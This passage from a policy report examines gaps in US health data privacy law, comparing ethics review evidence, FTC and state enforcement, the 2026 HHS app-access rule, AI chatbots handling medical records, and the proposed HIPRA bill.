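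The courts have given patients little help so far. The University of Chicago Medical Center shared patient data with Google for commercial purposes, and a patient named Dinerstein sued both and lost. Spector-Bagdady and Price see some hope in state law for patients who can show that an invasion of privacy cost them money. Few patients could show this, which also weakens the 2019 proposal for court review.

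Spector-Bagdady and Price are more hopeful about academic medical centers. These hospitals hold health records that companies want, and their researchers write the papers that make commercial products credible, so the hospitals could demand better protection for patients before sharing data. McCoy and colleagues describe a proposal by Cohen and Mello for committees that would review requests for data. Patients would hold at least half of the seats. The 2019 article had suggested including representatives of the people whose data is used, but did not say how many.

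This approach could work without a new law, and it would cover deals like the one in Chicago. It would not cover medication reminder apps or fitness trackers, because the companies behind them collect data directly from users.

### Does ethics review change anything?

The best available evidence comes from universities, an AI conference and users of an ethics worksheet. None of it comes from company boards of the kind proposed in 2019, so it can only suggest how such boards might perform.

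Ferretti and colleagues give reasons to doubt that existing ethics committees could take on the job. Committees reach different conclusions about similar projects, rarely disclose how they decide, and often depend on overworked volunteers. They usually review a project only before it starts, which doesn't suit exploratory data work, and many lack members who understand the technology.

Ferretti and colleagues would require review of research on anonymized data and extend review to later stages of a project. They also suggest a specialized "data review board" to assess a project's technical features and its effects on individuals and society. This board is close to the 2019 proposal, but they warn that adding another committee could duplicate work and make it less clear who is responsible. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often committees make mistakes.

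Guidance for these committees was also limited. *Big Data, Biomedical Research, and Ethics Review* (Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues, 2020) reports a February 2019 search for nonbinding guidance on the ethics of health-related big data research. The search found 49 documents, of which only 16 addressed ethics committees directly. Most of the recommendations endorsed a principle such as privacy without specifying who should promote it or how. The most common one, in 63% of the documents, was to ensure that researchers give people adequate information when asking for consent. When the 2019 article appeared two months later, committees already had plenty of principles and needed instructions more than new principles.

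At Stanford University, Bernstein and colleagues set up the Ethics and Society Review, which examines AI research for harm to society rather than to research participants. Applicants to one of the university's AI funding programs had to describe their project's risks and explain how its design would reduce them. At least two faculty members read each proposal. The program released no money until the review was complete, but it kept the final decision on funding.

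In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. The leaders of 23 small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their research. With so few respondents, the true share could be between 37% and 77%, according to Stanford University. The answers are also the researchers' own impressions, and Bernstein and colleagues had no earlier measure of their attitudes for comparison. A few participants had applied partly because of the review.

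One case resembles the workplace monitoring that Parasidis and colleagues worried about. Researchers in medicine and electrical engineering wanted to develop a way to sense stress at work, and recognized that oppressive employers could use it for surveillance. The panel asked what design features would prevent this. The researchers explained how they would protect the data, but not what would happen once a company sold the technology. They then promised that every paper from the project would describe the technology's privacy protections and why they mattered, and the panel accepted this. The review had made the researchers think about misuse, but their promise would not bind an employer.

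Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) reported bias as a risk in 80% of the projects reviewed and deliberate misuse in 61%. Asking research participants for consent would not address either risk.

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examined what researchers did after a review. Reviewers for the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference, can flag a paper for ethical concerns. The study compared 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn with the versions their authors later made public. In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing related to the concern, and in another 153 they had mainly changed the wording. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 cases (17%), for example by removing identifiers or obtaining consent.

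In the 25 review histories the researchers read closely, authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection. The study may understate the effect of the flags because it leaves out accepted papers and projects that authors abandoned. It may also overstate the effect, since some of the 76 could have changed for other reasons.

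The Stanford figure of 58% comes from a survey and the conference figure of 17% from reading papers, so they are not directly comparable. Both are consistent with the explanation that researchers respond to reviewers who control something they want, and that a review can change more if it comes before the work is done. A company's data ethics review board could meet early enough, but it would have little control over anything the developers wanted unless the law or the company gave it power to stop a project.

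Evidence from inside organizations supports the same conclusion. In early 2025, Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl interviewed 22 users of the Data Ethics Canvas for their paper *Brokering Ethics*. The canvas is a one-page set of questions from the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit. Eight of the users worked for private organizations and seven for the institute. The interviewees said the questions helped teams notice ethical problems and agree on them. Two described projects that did not go ahead because the risks were too great, and five described projects that could proceed because the team had found ways to deal with its concerns.

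People who ran workshops with the canvas often did not know whether anyone had acted on the results, and users reported no formal evaluation of its effects. Most of those interviewed advocated for the canvas in their organizations, so they probably gave a favorable picture, but one complained that the canvas identifies possible harms but "doesn't link to the enforcement work".

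## From 2023 to December 2026: health data law and the arrival of AI

No US government action on health apps since 2023 has required an ethics review. Regulators and state legislators have mostly added consent requirements, and a few limits that apply whether or not the user agrees. Over the same period, AI chatbots gave patients a new reason to move their records outside HIPAA's protection. In 2026, a Senate committee unanimously backed a bill that would protect records HIPAA no longer covers after such a move.

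### The Federal Trade Commission and the states

GoodRx offers an app that finds discounts on prescription drugs. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, fined the company $1.5 million for sharing users' prescriptions and health conditions with Facebook and Google after promising not to. HIPAA had never applied to GoodRx, as the legal scholar Gary Hsuanyu Liu notes in the Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone*.

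The FTC also enforced its Health Breach Notification Rule against GoodRx, the first time it had done so since issuing the rule in 2009. The rule requires companies that keep personal health records outside HIPAA to tell users and the FTC about a breach. The FTC counted GoodRx's sharing of data as a breach because users had not authorized it, even though no hacker had broken in. The settlement barred GoodRx from sharing users' health data for advertising. This is the kind of limit on use advocated in the 2019 article, but it binds only GoodRx.

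In 2024 the FTC amended its Health Breach Notification Rule so that it clearly covers health apps and treats unauthorized sharing as a breach. The agency had already taken this position in a 2021 policy statement, which it withdrew in 2026. The withdrawal alone did not exempt any app from the rule, because the 2024 amendments contain the same reading. But a company still has no breach to report if users click "agree" on a form that authorizes the sharing.

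Washington State went further in 2023 with its My Health My Data Act, which covers "consumer health data" held by companies outside HIPAA, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Senator Cassidy Introduces Sweeping Health Privacy Bill* explains. A company needs consent to collect more of this data than it needs to provide what the customer requested, and a signed authorization to sell any of it. McCoy and colleagues' running app could therefore record a route during a run without consent, and could track the runner for the rest of the day with it.

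Consumers can sue under the Washington law. Budhraja (2026) points out in *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, a commentary on the website of the health data company Sahha, that HIPAA has never allowed this. Nevada also has a consumer health privacy law. New York's legislature passed its own bill, and in *Protect New Yorkers' Private Health Information* the ACLU urged Governor Hochul to sign it.

### Hospital records in chatbots

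While the states were adding protection for data outside HIPAA, HHS made it easier for patients to move their records outside HIPAA's coverage. On 16 November 2026 it announced a final rule that recognizes personal health apps as a way for people to obtain their electronic records. Hospitals and other covered organizations will have 15 days to answer a request instead of 30, and can extend that once by 30 days (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). They must send the record to the patient's chosen app if they can produce it in the form the app needs. The rule takes effect on 19 January 2027 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*), and organizations then have 180 days to comply.

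The rule addresses a problem that Kristen Valdes, who runs the health data company b.well, has faced as a parent. Her daughter has a rare disease and specialists in several states, and keeping track of the daughter's records has meant using more than 40 patient portals. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients' access through personal health apps* (2026) reports that Valdes blamed an incident in her daughter's care on systems that had not shared a warning about a treatment.

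But the rule does not extend HIPAA to the apps. Pennic describes a "personal health application" as one that the consumer directs and that no covered organization or business associate manages, so by definition HIPAA does not bind it. Hospitals will have to decide what to tell patients about this, according to *HIPAA 15-Day Access Rule* from the compliance website HIPAA Path. The same site reports that HHS dropped the requirement that health care providers seek each patient's signature confirming receipt of the privacy notice. HHS expects the change to save about $798 million a year. The signature probably protected few people, for the reasons Parasidis and colleagues gave in 2019 for doubting notice and consent.

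OpenAI announced a health feature for its chatbot ChatGPT in January 2026 and opened it to US adults in July. Users can connect their medical records through b.well's network and add data from services such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal. They can ask the chatbot to explain a test result or help them prepare for an appointment. In January, OpenAI said it would store these conversations separately from other chats and would not use them to train its foundation models, the general-purpose models behind its products.

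When a patient sends a record to ChatGPT this way, HIPAA stops applying to that copy, because OpenAI is acting for the patient, not the hospital. If the hospital hired OpenAI to process the same record for its doctors, OpenAI would be a business associate and HIPAA would apply. Health Data Management notes that the November rule makes the same distinction, which matters because one technology company can offer both kinds of service.

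If OpenAI broke its promise about training, the FTC could treat that as deception, as it did with GoodRx's promise about sharing. But no federal privacy law required OpenAI to make the promise, and a competitor could offer a similar service without it.

### What AI changed, and calls to govern it

The 2019 article discussed "data analytics" and never mentioned AI, so applying its argument to chatbots and model training is a later extension. The argument fits fairly well, because AI has enlarged the gap that Parasidis and colleagues described. A discount app needs only the name of a drug, while a chatbot can often give better answers if it has the whole record, including old diagnoses and doctors' notes. Patients therefore have a good reason to share far more than before. Their conversations with a chatbot may also reveal an illness without mentioning a diagnosis.

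Developers also want health records to train AI models. According to The HIPAA Journal, HIPAA's privacy rules generally do not apply to research on de-identified records, so a developer who trains a model on them usually needs neither the patients' consent nor a full IRB review. Training is hard to reverse, because deleting a patient's file does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it.

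Limits on data could also harm future patients if they kept most records out of AI training. The legal scholar Charlotte Tschider points out that the most advanced AI applications rely on large stores of good data, and that some of these applications may allow earlier diagnosis of chronic diseases. Someone therefore has to weigh a project's benefits against its risks, and the 2019 article proposed that data ethics review boards do this.

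Other bodies have since asked for governance of health AI. In February 2026, when HHS requested advice on speeding up the use of AI in clinical care, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, urged it to put privacy first. EPIC (2026) argued that privacy is essential to better health outcomes. The 2019 article made a similar claim, that ethical review builds trust and encourages people to share data.

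The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health has six principles, among them protecting autonomy, promoting well-being and ensuring equity, which overlap with the Belmont Report's three. In its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can process text, images and other kinds of data, the WHO recommends that governments require independent audits and impact assessments once such models are in wide use. This is closer to the 2019 proposal than the FTC and state rules are, because someone would have to examine a system's effects on people as well as the consent forms. But the guidance does not bind governments, and the audits would come after release, whereas a data ethics review board could stop a project before it began.

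### HIPRA

The Health Information Privacy Reform Act (HIPRA, S. 3097) would come closer than any of these measures to closing the gap in federal privacy law. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican and physician who chairs the Senate health committee, introduced it on 4 November 2025. The committee voted 22–0 to advance it on 30 July 2026, and on 4 August Cassidy reported a substitute that replaced the whole text. The committee's summary, *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, describes the earlier version and is not a reliable account of the current one.

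Whether HIPAA protects a record depends on who holds it. HIPRA would instead protect identifiable information about a person's health, care or payment for care, even if no doctor or insurer ever handled it. The substitute added precise location data that could reveal an attempt to get health care. Covered companies would include wearable makers, app developers, data brokers and clinics that never bill insurance, according to Digital Health Insights' *What's next for the Senate bill* (2026).

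Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026), a law firm's account of the substitute bill, reports that companies could collect, process or keep only the health information that is reasonably necessary, with exceptions for purposes such as preventing fraud. They could give it to a government agency only with a warrant, subpoena or similar legal order. They would need written authorization, which people could revoke, to sell it or use it for marketing. They would have to delete a person's data within 30 days of a request.

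#### De-identified records

Under HIPRA, removing the 18 identifiers on HIPAA's checklist would no longer be enough to de-identify a record. A company would need at least an expert's determination, HIPAA's other method. The substitute also bans re-identification, with civil penalties. According to the Petrie-Flom Center article, the ban covers anyone who receives records stripped of names. On that reading, the ban would probably have prevented Facebook from attaching hospital records to its users' profiles without their permission, which the company considered doing in 2018.

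A record that met the stricter standard would no longer count as identifiable, so the bill's other limits would presumably not apply to it. AI developers could still train on large collections of such records without asking anyone for permission.

#### The rule for AI

The version introduced in 2025 would have required HHS only to publish guidance on how HIPAA's minimum necessary standard applies to data used for AI. Under that standard, an organization may use or disclose only as much health information as its purpose needs. The substitute would require HHS to issue binding regulations within a year of enactment and review them at least every three years. The regulations would cover information used to "train, develop, validate, modify, or operate" a model, according to the reported text quoted by Budhraja.

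Budhraja thinks "operate" is the most important of these verbs, because a rule that covered only training would not affect how a finished product handles its users' records. If a patient asks a chatbot whether a new sleeping pill is safe with her other medicines, the model needs her prescriptions and perhaps her kidney tests, but probably not her therapist's notes. A strict rule could require the company to withhold those notes from the model for this question.

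The AI section also covers records that HIPAA already protects, so it would affect hospitals that train or use models. The Petrie-Flom Center article therefore overstates its case when it says the bill would change nothing for hospitals.

How much this rule would protect people depends on how HHS lets companies describe their purposes. A company that wants to check a model's advice on sleeping pills may need a few thousand records. If the company instead says it wants to build the best possible medical model, it can argue that it needs every record it can get. The minimum necessary standard limits the amount of data for a given purpose, but it does not require the purpose to be a good one.

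HIPAA's existing standard also does not apply to uses a patient has authorized in writing. If HHS kept that exception, a company could avoid the limit by getting a signature, and the protection would again depend on whether people read what they sign.

#### Reasonable expectations and ethics review

As introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, the *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* directed HHS to permit uses without written authorization if they are "consistent with the individual's reasonable expectations". Liu's Petrie-Flom Center article, published after the committee vote, describes the bill as still containing this test. It is nearly the same as the test of fairness to individuals that Parasidis and colleagues proposed in 2019, but the idea is common in privacy law, so the similarity does not show that the senators borrowed it from them. Liu expects lawsuits over whose expectations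 count and how HHS would measure them. The 2019 article also left these questions open.

The introduced text did not require ethics review, and Alston & Bird's list of the main changes in the substitute does not include such a requirement. IRBs appear in that list only in an exception that would exempt IRB-governed research from the limits on collecting and keeping data. This exemption might lead some companies to seek review voluntarily, but it could also give them a reason to look for a lenient board, which is the danger of capture that the 2019 article described.

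#### What the committee removed

As introduced, the bill would have required a company to warn people, before it obtained their hospital records through HIPAA's right of access, that HIPAA would no longer protect the information. Makers of apps and wearables would have had to give a similar warning before generating wellness data such as step counts, and to let people opt out. Both requirements would have taken effect a year after enactment, even if HHS had not written a regulation, but the committee removed them.

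Budhraja calls the loss of the wellness warning the most consequential change for makers of consumer health products. Parasidis and colleagues might have been less concerned about it, because they doubted that notices protect people well. Still, a person who knows that HIPAA does not apply can better decide whether to send a chatbot a psychiatric record.

#### Delay and the bill's prospects

HHS would have to write most of the privacy and security rules within 18 months. In August 2026, Digital Health Insights expected real obligations in 2028 at the earliest, noting that HHS was then five years late with a HIPAA update it had proposed in 2021. HHS issued that update in November, as the rule on apps and faster access.

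Courts could also strike down HHS's rules. In 2024 the department issued a rule giving extra protection to reproductive health information in medical records, and in 2025 a federal judge in Texas held that it had exceeded its authority and struck the rule down nationwide. Liu thinks that HIPRA would make HHS's rules easier to defend in court, because Congress would have explicitly given it the power to write them, but that an agency expecting lawsuits will still write narrow rules. The FTC and HHS would enforce the bill, and individuals could not sue under it. State laws with stronger protection, such as Washington's, would stay in force.

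The bill had not become law by early December 2026. IFEBP's tracking page, *Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, lists its placement on the Senate calendar on 4 August as the last action. At the end of August it had no date for a vote and no companion bill in the House. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, a member will have to introduce it again.

### One hospital record under three sets of rules

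A woman leaves the hospital after treatment for severe depression and wants a chatbot to help her follow her discharge plan. Her record contains her medicines, her blood tests, her doctors' notes and the fact that her brother has the same illness.

In 2019 no chatbot could have done this well, but she could have asked the hospital to send her record to an app company. The hospital had 30 days to respond. HIPAA did not apply to the company's copy. The FTC could act if the company deceived her, but it had never enforced its breach notification rule. If she clicked "agree" on terms that allowed the company to sell the record or train a model on it, federal privacy law would probably not have stopped the company from doing so.

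In December 2026 the hospital still has 30 days, because the new deadline has not taken effect. Digital Health Insights reports that since 2020 federal rules have required hospitals to release records to whichever app a patient chooses, and have left them little control over how the app uses the records. If the company shares her record without her authorization, it may now have to notify her and the FTC. If she lives in Washington State, the company needs her signature to sell the record, and she can sue if it sells without one. Whether it may train a model on her record depends mainly on what it promised and what she agreed to.

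If HIPRA became law and HHS finished its regulations, the hospital could require the company to accept in writing any terms of use she set, but could not use this power as an excuse to refuse the transfer. The company would have to delete the record within 30 days if she asked, and could not give it to the police without a warrant or similar order. HHS's rule on AI would limit how much of the record the company could use to answer her questions or train its models. She could not sue under the act if the company broke these rules.

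Suppose the company then wants to use thousands of such records to build a model that predicts who will relapse, and to license it to employers. It asks her to sign an authorization, and she does. Unless HHS has prohibited this use, the company could probably go ahead. An employer might then hold the model's prediction against her brother when he applies for a job, although he never used the chatbot and was never asked for his consent.
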